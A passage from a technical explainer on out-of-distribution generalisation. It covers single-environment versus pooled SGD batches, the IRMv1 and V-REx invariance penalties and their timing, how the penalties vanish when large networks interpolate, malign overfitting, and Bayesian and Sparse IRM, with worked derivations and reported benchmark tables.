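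The one-dimensional condition is more accurate, though still imperfect, and puts the threshold at $M \approx 6.4$. When training stops may explain the remaining gap. At $M = 5$ the multipliers are 1.3 and 0.8, so the spurious part typically grows by about 2% a step, compared with 5% for the invariant part. The invariant part takes about 142 steps to grow a thousandfold. By then the spurious part has typically grown only 16-fold, to 0.016, and its square is negligible. The spurious part would become substantial after about 200 more steps. If this is right, alternation near the threshold delays the spurious feature rather than removing it, and the model is invariant only because training stops before that feature becomes substantial.

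(There is another possible explanation. The printed update omits a factor of 2 from the gradient of the printed loss. If the code used the full gradient, the effective step was 0.1, and the predicted threshold is about 4.6.)

A further simulation compares the two methods with three invariant and two spurious directions, $d = 40$ and an average spurious signal of 0.5. HeteroSGD eliminated the spurious signal, while PooledSGD fitted both the invariant and spurious signals, even though its batches were twice as large (5,600 measurements against 2,800).

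Noisy pooled batches did not produce the same useful fluctuations in an experiment by Xu and colleagues. They ran PooledSGD with only 80 measurements per batch, for $d = 30$ and five directions of each kind. Training was unstable, and the model stayed far from both the invariant solution and the pooled one. They have no proof for this case.

### How this differs from the game

The swings reduce the use of colour only temporarily in Ahuja and colleagues' game, but in HeteroSGD the swings themselves shrink the spurious part when there is enough heterogeneity.

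Alternating batches wouldn't remove the spurious feature in plain linear regression, because the effect depends on the model's structure as well as the data. Take a linear model with a single weight $w$ and update $w \leftarrow w + \eta(s - w)$. With the same step of 0.5 and the same signals of +3 and −1.8, the weight settles into alternating between 1.4 and −0.2. Its average is 0.6, which equals the pooled answer. In the matrix model, the correction is proportional to $u$, so a part that has shrunk is slow to recover. In the linear model, the correction doesn't shrink in proportion to the weight.

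### Does it happen in deep networks?

Nobody seems to have shown that alternating between environments removes spurious features by itself. Xu and colleagues extend their theorem to a network with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs, because learning such a network can be written as a matrix sensing problem. But their algorithm for this network discards samples that give large outputs and rescales the weights after each step by an amount that depends on the unknown signals. They suggest estimating that amount from the data, but report no experiments with the network.

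The closest evidence from deep networks is about groups of images within a single dataset. *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (2023) describes an image classifier that quickly learns to associate sky with planes. Training then begins to oscillate along that association, because some images with a lot of sky show something else, and the network slowly reduces its use of the feature. With very small steps, training does not oscillate and the network's use of the feature keeps growing. This matches the role of step size in HeteroSGD, but the image classifier's batches were not separated by environment.

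Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, report that larger steps reduced reliance on spurious features across a range of datasets and architectures. They too used ordinary mixed batches. Their main setting is also easier than the Colored MNIST task described earlier, because only the invariant feature predicts the training labels perfectly. Fitting the training data well therefore favors the invariant feature even without oscillation. Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, prove a related effect in which small batches and large steps shrink the first-layer weights on irrelevant inputs. Irrelevant inputs are much easier to remove than spurious ones, since ignoring them doesn't reduce training accuracy.

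The idea of single-environment batches also appears in evolutionary theory. In *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025) simulate populations in which every individual meets a randomly chosen environment in each generation. At a population size of 128, generalists became more common than in a population that evolved under the average conditions. They compare this to training on one domain at a time, but the analogy is loose because individuals in the same generation meet different environments, whereas a HeteroSGD step uses only one.

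Xu and colleagues suggest that their result partly explains why standard training can produce robust models without any special method for invariance. It seems unlikely to explain much of this, because standard training usually shuffles the data, which makes it PooledSGD. A direct test would train the same deep network on the same data with shuffled batches and with single-environment batches, over a range of step sizes, and include a spurious feature that keeps its sign.

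## Why does penalty-based training depend on when the penalty is switched on?

Penalty-based methods train one model on the ordinary loss plus a penalty for lack of invariance. The result can depend on what the model has learned by the time the penalty takes effect. A strong penalty from the first step can prevent the model from learning anything useful, while a late one meets a model that already relies on the spurious feature. (In a network that fits every training example, a late penalty may also have nothing left to correct.)

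### The IRMv1 and V-REx penalties

The IRMv1 objective is

$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial R^e(w \cdot \Phi)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right],$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. Here $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself, and $w$ is a single number that multiplies it. Training never changes $w$, which stays at 1. The derivative is zero in an environment if neither stretching nor shrinking all the outputs slightly would lower the risk there. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), Martin Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, uses its square to measure how far $w = 1$ is from optimal, for any convex loss.

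V-REx comes from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), by Krueger, Caballero and colleagues. It penalises the variance of the risks across environments:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}|} \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_e\big[R^e(\Phi)\big].$$

A penalty weight of zero gives ERM, and as the weight grows, training focuses more on making the risks equal. Krueger and colleagues also tried minimising the worst weighted combination of the risks, with negative weights allowed, but found that penalising the variance was simpler, more stable and more effective.

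IRMv1 compares a model with rescaled versions of itself inside each environment, whereas V-REx compares the environments with each other. The two therefore behave differently even when there is only one feature.

### A trap for large spurious weights

Take the feature from the linear game, with variance 1 and best weights of 0.8 and 0.6 in the two environments. Let $b$ be the model's weight on it, and let the risk be half the mean squared error:

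$$R^e(b) = L_e - c_e b + \tfrac{1}{2} b^2,$$

where $c_e$ is the best weight in environment $e$ and $L_e$ is the risk of always predicting zero. Multiplying $b$ by $w$ and differentiating at $w = 1$ gives $b(b - c_e)$. The IRMv1 penalty, averaged over the two environments, is therefore the mean of $b^2(b - c_e)^2$:

$$P(b) = b^2\left[(b - 0.7)^2 + 0.01\right].$$

This penalty has two minima, one at $b = 0$, where it is 0, and one at $b \approx 0.685$, where it is 0.0048. The barrier between them peaks at 0.0163, at $b \approx 0.365$. At 0.685 the weight is close to the best value in both environments, so rescaling it would gain little in either.

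With a strong penalty (weight 1,000) and small gradient steps, the spurious weight $b$ shrinks to 0.0007 if it is below about 0.364 when the penalty is switched on. If it is larger, it moves to 0.685 and stays there. Ordinary training moves $b$ from 0 towards 0.7, so in this example the penalty has to start before $b$ passes about 0.364 to remove most of the spurious weight.

The trap doesn't exist for every spurious feature. Write $m$ for the mean of the two best weights and $h$ for half the gap between them. Then

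$$P'(b) = 2b\left(2b^2 - 3mb + m^2 + h^2\right),$$

and the bracket has two distinct roots only if $m^2 > 8h^2$, which means that $h$ is less than about 0.354 of $m$ in size. For 0.8 and 0.6 the ratio is 0.14. For 1.0 and 0.4 it is 0.43, so the penalty has its only minimum at zero and can remove a weight of any size. A feature whose best weight changes sign between the environments can never cause a trap.

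Grunenwald and colleagues found that IRMv1's test accuracy on text tended to rise as they widened the gap between their training environments. The trap may be one reason, though a wider gap also increases the penalty on a spurious feature in general.

In Colored MNIST, a strong penalty may not stop a model from using colour. If a model uses only colour and the risk is the log loss, the penalty has a barrier where the model gives a probability of about 69% to the label that colour indicates. Under a strong penalty, a less confident model would stop using colour, while a more confident one would settle at about 84% and keep using it.

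V-REx has no such trap in the one-feature example. If $L_e$ is the same in both environments, the risks differ only through $c_e b$. Their variance is then $0.01b^2$, which has a single minimum at $b = 0$, so the starting point doesn't affect where training ends.

But $L_e$ may differ between environments. Suppose it is 0.6 in the environment where the best weight is 0.8, and 0.5 in the other. Both risks are then 0.325 at $b = 0.5$, so a strong V-REx penalty pushes the model towards a weight of 0.5 on the spurious feature.

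### Why the penalty shouldn't start at once

Starting the penalty early, before the spurious weight grows, may avoid the trap, but IRMv1 can also hold an invariant feature's weight near zero. If a feature's best weight is 1 in both environments, the penalty is $b^2(b-1)^2$, which is zero at both $b = 0$ and $b = 1$, with a barrier between them at $b = 0.5$. With a penalty weight of 1,000 from the first step, the feature's weight never exceeds 0.0005.

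Suppose a model has both features and they are uncorrelated. In ordinary training from zero, their weights grow in proportion, so the invariant weight is at 0.5 when the spurious one is at 0.35. If the penalty acted on each feature separately, it would have to start when the weights were between 50% and 52% of their final ERM values, and hitting such a narrow window would take luck.

In fact the penalty combines the features. With weights $a$ on the invariant feature and $b$ on the spurious one, it is

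$$P(a, b) = \big[a(a-1) + b(b-0.7)\big]^2 + 0.01\,b^2.$$

The squared bracket is zero on a circle through (0, 0), (1, 0) and the ERM solution (1, 0.7), so a model at the ERM solution can move along the circle to (1, 0). On the way, the invariant weight rises slightly above 1 and then returns to 1, and the penalty falls throughout. With only one feature, the circle reduces to two separate points, 0 and 0.7, so that model gets stuck.

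The table gives the final weights for a penalty weight of 1,000 and small steps.

| Penalty starts | Spurious feature alone | Invariant feature alone | Both: invariant weight | Both: spurious weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the first step | 0.0007 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0000 |
| At 40% of the ERM weights | 0.0007 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0000 |
| At 60% of the ERM weights | 0.685 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.03 |
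| At the ERM solution | 0.685 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.03 |

When both features are present, switching the penalty on too early makes training fail badly, while switching it on late does no harm. This result is for a linear model with unlimited data, though, which cannot memorise. Training can also be slow, because a large penalty weight requires very small steps.

### Schedules in practice

Experimenters delay the strong penalty. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, whose code adapts that of Arjovsky and colleagues, keeps the penalty weight at 1 for the first 50 to 250 steps and then raises it to between 100 and 1,000,000, with the step and the new weight drawn at random for each configuration. Arjovsky and colleagues selected settings within these ranges, raising the weight to about 91,257 after 190 steps. Training lasted 501 epochs, according to *Fishr*, so the strong penalty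 was active for about the last 310.

By comparison, a penalty weight of 1 moves the solution in the one-feature example only from 0.700 to 0.693, so the first phase is close to ERM.

By step 190, when the penalty is switched on, the network has probably learned to rely on colour, yet Arjovsky and colleagues still reached 66.9% test accuracy. This result fits the two-feature model better, because if the one-feature trap were the full explanation, the penalty would have come too late.

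The timing matters in practice, but perhaps not for the reasons above. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) reran the original algorithm with a range of jump times. The algorithm worked on Colored MNIST for particular jump times, between about 200 and 300, but no jump time worked well on an extended version of the task.

The two-feature model explains why an early jump would fail but not why a late one would. If the runs lasted about 500 steps, a late jump may have left too little time for the network to change. The network may also have begun to memorise noisy labels by then, which shrinks the penalty.

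The same paper found that IRMv1 worked consistently on Colored MNIST, even with no jump, when the network used batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales its internal signals. So the objective doesn't inherently require a delay. The delay may compensate for a network and optimiser that work poorly together. Where a delay is necessary, choosing its length is difficult for the same reason as choosing when to stop, because held-out accuracy favours models that rely on colour.

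### Batch size and other remedies

Noise might help when training gets stuck. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* argues that invariant methods get stuck near poor local optima because each step is usually computed from the whole training set. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues compared that practice with small batches and with three techniques designed to improve large-batch training, measuring accuracy on Colored MNIST averaged over several test environments. The best of the three techniques was sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss.

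| Method | Whole training set | With sharpness-aware minimisation | Small batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.13 | 67.79 | 68.33 |
| IRMv0 | 65.39 | 66.99 | 68.37 |
| Ensemble game | 65.69 | 66.23 | 67.73 |
| REx | 67.42 | 67.82 | 68.42 |
| Average of seven methods | 67.02 | 67.63 | 68.44 |

IRMv0 is a variant that trains the classifier and penalises the gradient with respect to all its weights. With small batches, every method did better and the differences between them almost vanished. Some of the earlier rankings may therefore have reflected how well each method worked with large batches.

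The gain is small, averaging 1.4 points, and noise may not be its cause. A small-batch run makes 10,000 updates (200 passes over 50,000 images in batches of 1,000), while a large-batch run makes 500. A model moving slowly towards the invariant solution would also benefit from 20 times as many updates. Training on the whole dataset for 10,000 steps would distinguish between the two explanations.

Small batches also inflate the IRMv1 penalty, because the square of a noisy gradient is too large on average. The excess is the variance of a single example's gradient divided by the batch size. The thesis avoids it by multiplying the gradients from two independent batches instead of squaring the gradient from one.

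On Colored MNIST the difference can be serious. For the ideal shape-based model, the true penalty is zero, but squaring the gradient from a batch of 256 gives about 0.0009 on average. Multiplied by the penalty weight of 91,257, that adds about 80 to a loss of 0.56. A model that outputs zero for every image avoids this added loss, so training with the naive estimate pushes the outputs towards zero.

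Zhang and colleagues also report that their two-level version of the ensemble game beat all the baselines in nearly all settings across seven datasets. In one of these, CelebA, the task is to recognise smiles in photographs of faces, and hair colour is the spurious feature.

Researchers still choose penalties largely by trial and error. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) describes choosing an objective and its strength as an empirical search problem. It cites *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), whose subtitle presents it as a step towards mitigating this "optimization dilemma". Wang, He and Cui aim to predict a penalty's effect from its formula.

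### Why some spurious weight remains

Wang, He and Cui apply Landau theory, which physicists use to describe how order appears in a material, such as magnetism in cooling iron. They expand an energy function in powers of a small quantity and see which terms dominate when that quantity is near zero. Here the energy is the training objective, and the small quantity is the model's use of a spurious feature.

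In their basic model, the weight on a feature is the product of two trainable numbers, $\beta = w\theta$, as in a small two-layer network. This $w$ is an ordinary parameter, not IRMv1's fixed scale. The argument has four steps.

1. Near zero, the ordinary loss contains the term $-\bar{c}\,w\theta$, where $\bar{c}$ is the average usefulness of the feature. This term is of second order, since it multiplies two small numbers.
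2. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, adds $\frac{\mu}{2}(w^2 + \theta^2)$, which is also of second order.
3. The IRMv1 penalty starts with $\lambda\,\overline{c_e^2}\,w^2\theta^2$, where the bar means the average over environments. This is of fourth order, so near zero it is negligible compared with the other two terms.
4. The feature therefore starts to grow whenever $|\bar{c}| > \mu$, for any finite penalty weight. The penalty only limits how far it grows.

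By contrast, a second-order penalty can stop the feature from growing at all, because it contains $w^2$ directly. One example is a penalty on differences in the representation's average value between environments.

For a simplified objective with squared loss, they derive the final weight exactly:

$$|\beta^\star| = \frac{\Big[\,|a| - \sqrt{\mu(\mu + \lambda_2\gamma)}\,\Big]_+}{m + \lambda_4\gamma}.$$

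Here $a$ is the feature's usefulness, $m$ is the curvature of the loss, and $\gamma$ measures how much the feature varies across environments. The weights on the second-order and fourth-order penalties are $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_4$, and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values with zero.

With $a = 0.7$, $\mu = 0.2$ and $m = \gamma = 1$, the feature has a weight of 0.5 without an invariance penalty. A second-order penalty reduces the weight to zero at $\lambda_2 = 2.25$. A fourth-order penalty reduces it to 0.05 at $\lambda_4 = 9$ and to 0.005 at $\lambda_4 = 99$, but never to zero. The weights of 0.0007 and 0.0005 in the table above are leftovers of the same kind.

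The V-REx penalty is also fourth-order if the environments have the same $L_e$. Otherwise it has a second-order term, which can encourage or discourage use of the feature, as in the example where V-REx favoured a weight of 0.5.

A tiny leftover weight may not affect accuracy, but it means a rule such as "train until the spurious weight is zero" would never end an IRMv1 run.

The theory describes the solution that training converges to, but not the path it takes. Its derivation starts from a model that doesn't use the feature, and the experiments used neither a delayed penalty nor early stopping. The theory therefore can't predict the effect of suddenly increasing the penalty partway through training.

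### Sharp drops and slow runs

The next term in the IRMv1 penalty is negative when a feature is useful in the same direction in every environment. Wang, He and Cui predict from this that a model's use of a spurious feature may not fall steadily as the penalty weight rises, and may drop sharply at high weights. They found such non-monotonic paths for IRMv1 in simulations.

The one-feature example has such a drop. If training starts from zero with the penalty already on, the final weight is 0.69 at a penalty weight of 7.7 but 0.16 at 7.8. The barrier forms at a penalty weight of about 7.73, and above that the model stops at a new minimum close to zero.

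Just below the threshold, training is very slow. At a penalty weight of 7.7 and a step size of 0.01, $b$ is about 0.17 and almost stationary after 500 steps, and it passes 0.6 only after roughly 1,700. Someone who stopped at step 500 would conclude that the penalty had suppressed most of the feature, although the model was still slowly learning it.

Wang, He and Cui measured a related quantity, the time a settled model needs to recover from a small disturbance. The number of steps until 90% of the disturbance has gone is about

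$$N_{90} \approx \frac{\ln 10}{\eta\,\kappa},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\kappa$ is the curvature of the objective in its flattest direction. At their step size of 0.03, a curvature of 0.2 gives about 380 steps and a curvature of 0.02 about 3,800.

For second-order penalties, the curvature falls to zero at the penalty weight just large enough to remove the feature, so recovery time grows without limit as the weight approaches that value. V-REx and similar penalties had no such point in the tests. With IRMv1, recovery time peaked at an intermediate weight but remained finite. The measured times were within 0.6% of the predictions, although the model had only two parameters and used exact gradients.

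Comparing penalty weights after a fixed number of steps is therefore unreliable, because a run at one weight may have converged while a run at another is still changing.

### How strong should the penalty be?

Wang, He and Cui also trained networks on MNIST images with a bright marker in one corner as the spurious feature. The digit's shape predicted the label with 25% noise, as in Colored MNIST. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. With this much noise, a model that uses only shape can reach about 0.75. At test time the marker's correlation with the label was reversed, and ERM scored about 0.22.

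In one version, all four environments contained the same digit images and differed only in the markers. V-REx with a penalty weight of 30,000 cut the network's response to the marker to 0.6% of its original size and scored 0.735. The penalty was active from the first of the 2,000 steps, so no delay was needed in this setting. IRMv1 damaged the network's use of shape sooner than V-REx did.

In another version, each environment had its own matched set of digit images. V-REx scored only 0.545 at a penalty weight of 1,000. Fishr, which penalises differences in the variance of gradients, also scored low. Raising its weight from 1,000,000 to 10,000,000 cut the marker response from 15% to 1.3%, but the network also became worse at recognising digits, and its test score barely changed, from 0.552 to 0.543.

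When the images differ, shape also varies slightly between environments by chance, and a strong penalty acts on those differences too. But each environment in this version had only a quarter as many training images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. This version is more realistic, because real environments rarely contain identical examples.

Grunenwald and colleagues show a similar trade-off in text in their experiment with actors' names. They measured sensitivity to the names as the drop in accuracy when a review contains a misleading name instead of no name, averaged over positive and negative reviews.

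| Training | Penalty weight | Sensitivity to names | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 0.186 | 0.739 |
| IRMv1 | 10 | 0.146 | 0.745 |
| IRMv1 | 100 | 0.049 | 0.704 |

Raising the weight from 10 to 100 removed two-thirds of the remaining sensitivity and lowered accuracy by about four points. Grunenwald and colleagues warn that the value of 0.049 may look better than it is, because effects of opposite sign in the two classes partly cancel.

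The timing of the penalty probably matters less in this experiment, because only a linear layer was trained on top of a frozen language model, so the useful features existed before training began. The same approach worked well on short biographies, where the task was to tell two professions apart and gender was the spurious feature. Across ten pairs of professions, IRMv1 raised average test accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%.

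### When equal risks are the wrong goal

V-REx can make risks equal by improving the worse environment or by damaging the better one. Suppose two environments have risks of 0.1 and 0.5. The derivative of the V-REx objective with respect to the lower risk is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(0.1 - 0.5) = 0.5 - 0.2\lambda,$$

which is negative when the penalty weight is above 2.5. Beyond that point, raising the lower risk improves the objective. The threshold is 1 divided by the gap, so a large gap at the moment the penalty starts makes this more likely.

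On Colored MNIST, the penalty is meant to raise the training loss somewhat, because the model has to stop using colour. A model that assigns 85% probability to the label indicated by colour has a log loss of 0.51 in one training environment and 0.34 in the other. A shape-based model has a log loss of 0.56 in both, so switching from colour to shape raises the loss slightly in the first environment and much more in the second.

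In other settings, a model does better in one environment for good reasons. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, study training that aims to make a language model respond to the same request in the same way however it is phrased. Their environments are different forms of a request. Some are multiple-choice or true/false questions, which a program can mark reliably. Others are open-ended, and another model judges the answers, often less reliably. V-REx can then close the gap between environments by making the model worse at the reliably marked questions.

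Their remedy is to treat the reliable form as an anchor. The penalty is

$$\sum_{c \neq \mathrm{anchor}} \Big(R_c - \mathrm{sg}\big[R_{\mathrm{anchor}}\big]\Big)^2,$$

where sg, for stop-gradient, means that training treats the value as a constant when it computes the gradient. The penalty can then push an open-ended risk of 0.5 down towards an anchor risk of 0.1, but it exerts no direct pressure on the anchor. (The forms share one set of parameters, so an update for one can still affect another.)

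The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model handled every form of the same request correctly. The baseline is GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to a prompt relative to each other. "New" means that different models and procedures generated the test prompts.

| Training | Safety | Safety, new | Moral choices | Moral choices, new | Maths | Maths, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
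| GRPO | 71.2 | 13.7 | 34.3 | 14.7 | 64.6 | 40.7 |
| GRPO with V-REx | 35.4 | 8.8 | 7.2 | 3.7 | 60.7 | 42.5 |
| GRPO with anchored penalty | 84.6 | 60.8 | 59.9 | 47.8 | 63.7 | 61.1 |

V-REx hurt performance most on safety and moral choices, where open-ended answers are hard to mark. It made little difference in maths, where a program can check most answers. Wang, Yao and colleagues plotted reward during training, and the V-REx runs on those first two tasks stagnated early or got worse. That pattern fits their explanation, but a penalty that was too strong could also produce it.

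The anchored penalty requires knowing in advance which environment to trust. Colored MNIST has no such environment, since colour is misleading in both. Anchoring to the one with the lower risk would favour the environment where colour best predicts the label.

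## What happens if a large network is trained until it fits every example?

A large network can fit every training example, including those with noisy labels. Researchers call this *interpolation*. Once the network interpolates, the invariance penalties are close to zero whatever features it uses, so they no longer encourage it to use the invariant ones.

### How the penalties vanish

Take a single example under the log loss. Let $m$ be its margin, meaning the model's score in favour of the correct label. The loss, and its derivative with respect to IRMv1's fixed scale, are

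$$\ell(m) = \ln(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad \frac{d}{dw}\,\ell(wm)\bigg|_{w=1} = -\frac{m}{1 + e^{m}}.$$

The table shows the case where every example in an environment has the same margin. The last column uses the penalty weight from the original Colored MNIST experiments.

| Margin | Probability of correct label | Loss | Derivative | Squared derivative × 91,257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 | −0.238 | 5,187 |
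| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | −0.033 | 102 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | −0.00045 | 0.019 |
| 15 | 99.99997% | 0.0000003 | −0.0000046 | 0.000002 |

Even a weight this high makes no difference once the margins are large. The calculation is the same whether the score comes from shape, colour or memorising the image.

The V-REx penalty also shrinks toward zero. If the risks in two environments are both below 0.001, their variance is at most 0.00000025, so even with a weight of 10,000 the penalty adds no more than 0.0025 to the loss.

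A shape-based model on Colored MNIST also has an IRMv1 penalty of zero, but only because positive and negative derivatives cancel. The derivative is −0.27 on the 75% of images that the model gets right and +0.82 on the rest, which averages to zero. In a network that has memorised its labels, the derivative is close to zero on every image, so the penalty is close to zero without any cancellation.

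Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that any model with zero loss in every training environment also solves the full IRM problem, whatever features it uses. (With the log loss, a network only approaches zero as its scores grow.)

They also trained ordinary ERM networks on 10,000 or 20,000 Colored MNIST images, recording the V-REx penalty without applying it and tracking the share of test images whose prediction could be changed by changing the colour. Both started low and rose as the network learned colour. The share then fell somewhat as the network learned shape and levelled off at 60% to 70%, while the penalty kept falling almost to zero. The penalty fell faster in wider networks and on smaller datasets. A low penalty can therefore mean that the network is untrained or that it has memorised its training data, so the penalty is a poor stopping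 signal by itself.

Training with the IRMv1 or V-REx penalty helped only partly. The penalty still decayed to zero while 20% to 40% of predictions depended on colour. IRMv1's test accuracy fell from 67.5% with 50,000 training images to 26.2% with 5,000, not far above ERM's 21.0%.

### Malign overfitting

Many models fit the same training data. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some simple problems, no learning rule can select an invariant model from among them.

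Their model has two equally likely labels, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and an input drawn from

$$\mathbf{x} \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}\big(y\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_c + y\,\theta\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_s,\ \sigma^2 I\big).$$

The vector $\boldsymbol{\mu}_c$ is the invariant signal, and the perpendicular vector $\boldsymbol{\mu}_s$ is the spurious one. Environments differ only in $\theta$, which lies between −1 and 1, and the first training environment has $\theta_1 = 1$. A linear classifier's *robust error* is its error at the worst possible $\theta$, so a good classifier has to use $\boldsymbol{\mu}_c$ and ignore $\boldsymbol{\mu}_s$.

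For suitable signal strengths and enough input dimensions, three things then hold, each with probability at least 99%:

1. A two-stage method, described below, finds a classifier whose robust error is as small as one likes.
2. A very simple rule, the average of $y\mathbf{x}$ over the data, fits every training example with a clear margin.
3. Any classifier that a learning rule produces from the data, and that fits every example with at least a given margin, has a robust error of at least 50%.

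The third claim covers every learning rule, including those that use the environment labels. That margin can be arbitrarily small if the problem is chosen to match.

The proof first narrows the problem to classifiers of the form $\sum_i \beta_i y_i \mathbf{x}_i$, with one coefficient per training example. The signals point in random directions in a space with far more dimensions than examples, so any part of the classifier outside the span of the data is almost certainly useless. In such a space the examples are also nearly perpendicular, so fitting an example depends mostly on its own coefficient. To fit all of them, the coefficients in the first environment must have a positive sum, which brings the spurious signal into the classifier.

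An invariant classifier would need to cancel the spurious component $\boldsymbol{\mu}_s$. Suppose $\theta_2 = 0.5$. The average of $y\mathbf{x}$ is then about $\boldsymbol{\mu}_c + \boldsymbol{\mu}_s$ in the first environment and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_c + 0.5\boldsymbol{\mu}_s$ in the second. Subtracting half of the first average from the second leaves $0.5\boldsymbol{\mu}_c$. But this puts negative coefficients on the first environment's examples, so the classifier can't fit them all.

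An invariant classifier that fits all the data does exist. A classifier pointing along $\boldsymbol{\mu}_c$ is one example, if the target error is small enough. But the data don't contain enough information to distinguish it from the many other classifiers that fit equally well.

The two-stage method does the subtraction automatically:

1. Split each environment's data in half. On the first halves, fit a separate classifier for each environment, and let these interpolate.
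2. On the second halves, learn only how to weight the two classifiers. Choose the two weights that best predict the labels, subject to the combined output having the same average on positive examples in both environments.

With just two numbers to adjust, the second stage can't memorise its data, so the invariance constraint keeps its force.

The theorem proves only that bad problems exist. It requires the spurious signal at full strength to be stronger than the invariant one, and $\theta_2$ can't be too negative. With equal amounts of data from the two environments and the largest margin the theorem allows, $\theta_2$ must be above about −0.01. The theorem therefore doesn't cover balanced environments in which the spurious feature clearly changes sign. Those environments were also the easy case for the bounded game and for alternating batches.

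The simulations agree with the theory. Wald and colleagues used 800 examples with $\theta_1 = 1$ and 100 with $\theta_2 = 0$, and increased the number of dimensions. IRMv1, V-REx and three similar methods beat ERM in low dimensions. Once the models interpolated, that advantage shrank, and IRMv1 became practically identical to ERM. In the linear case, this happens because IRMv1 with vanishing weight decay converges to the largest-margin classifier when the data are linearly separable, and ERM favours the same classifier.

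Their test on real images used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the spurious feature. They trained linear classifiers on random features computed from a frozen, pretrained network, with a penalty on the gap in false negatives between backgrounds. The penalty narrowed the gap until the number of features reached about 1,000. At that point the classifier began to fit every training example, and the penalty stopped working. In the two-stage version, the penalty narrowed the gap by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

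### Bayesian and Sparse IRM

Two methods from 2022 try to keep the penalty working in a large network without cutting training short.

Bayesian IRM replaces the single classifier on top of the representation with a probability distribution over classifiers. At each stage of training, it estimates one distribution from all the data and one for each environment. It then penalises the representation if classifiers drawn from an environment's own distribution fit that environment better than classifiers drawn from the shared one. To save time, it estimates each environment's distribution by moving the centre of the shared one a single gradient step. Training took 1.5 times as long as with IRMv1 for a small network and 1.1 times as long for ResNet-18, a standard image network with over ten million parameters.

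The idea is presumably that a spread of classifiers is harder to fit to every example than a single one. Lin and colleagues prove that the penalty vanishes for an invariant representation as the data grow. They don't prove that it stays positive when a memorising network uses spurious features, which matters more here. Still, training with the penalty did much better than IRMv1 in their experiments. With 5,000 Colored MNIST images, it reached 60.0% test accuracy, compared with 64.2% for ERM with the colour removed.

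Sparse IRM (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, 2022) limits how many of the representation's connections can be active. Each connection has a trainable probability of being active, and the probabilities must add up to no more than a fixed limit. This constraint applies throughout training, because a network that has already memorised its data may have few invariant features left for later pruning to keep.

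Both papers tested ResNet-18 on two artificial datasets. ColoredObject places objects on coloured backgrounds, and CifarMnist joins a photograph to a handwritten digit that acts as the spurious feature. The spurious feature matches the label 99.9% of the time in one training environment, 70% in the other, and 10% at test. The test accuracies below are from Zhou and colleagues.

| Method | ColoredObject | CifarMnist |
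|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.6 | 39.5 |
| ERM with the sparsity limit | 54.4 | 40.1 |
| IRMv1 | 72.5 | 51.3 |
| IRMv1, pruned after training | 58.4 | 56.7 |
| Bayesian IRM | 78.1 | 59.3 |
| IRMv1 with the sparsity limit | 87.4 | 63.9 |
| ERM without the spurious feature | 87.9 | 83.7 |

(The ensemble game scored 55.7% and 46.7% in Lin and colleagues' tests, ahead of ERM but behind IRMv1.)

The second row is the most informative because it shows that sparsity alone barely helped, so the gain comes from combining it with the penalty. Zhou and colleagues argue that the method works because spurious and random features always far outnumber invariant ones and so can't fit within the sparsity limit. That seems doubtful for Colored MNIST, where colour is much simpler than shape. More likely, the limit prevents memorisation and the penalty then removes colour.

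On Colored MNIST, widening the network from 160 to 640 units per layer lowered IRMv1's test accuracy from 68.5% to 60.2%, while Sparse IRM's rose from 70.0% to 73.6%. Zhou and colleagues also trained a second network to guess an image's colour from the learned representation. Its guesses were right 89% of the time for IRMv1 and no better than chance, at 50%, for Sparse IRM.

These results need independent confirmation because the two papers share authors. The theory is also in some doubt. Zhou and colleagues offer a proof that sparsity selects the invariant features in a linear model, but *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity* (2025) claims the "first correct non-asymptotic analysis" of the same formulation, which implies that the earlier proof has an error.

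*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) again finds that IRMv1 overfits through spurious features, and proposes extending IRMv1's penalty to artificially varied environments. *RELand* (2023), a study of landmine risk with medium-sized datasets, takes the simpler approach of starting with a small network.

### What early stopping can and can't do

Stopping before the network has memorised its data should also keep the penalty effective. The best-known evidence comes from a related method, group DRO, which minimises the worst-performing group's loss instead of the average loss. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) defined each group by a label and a spurious attribute, such as waterbirds on land. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on Waterbirds, CelebA (blond or dark hair, with gender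 as the spurious attribute) and MultiNLI (whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the spurious attribute).

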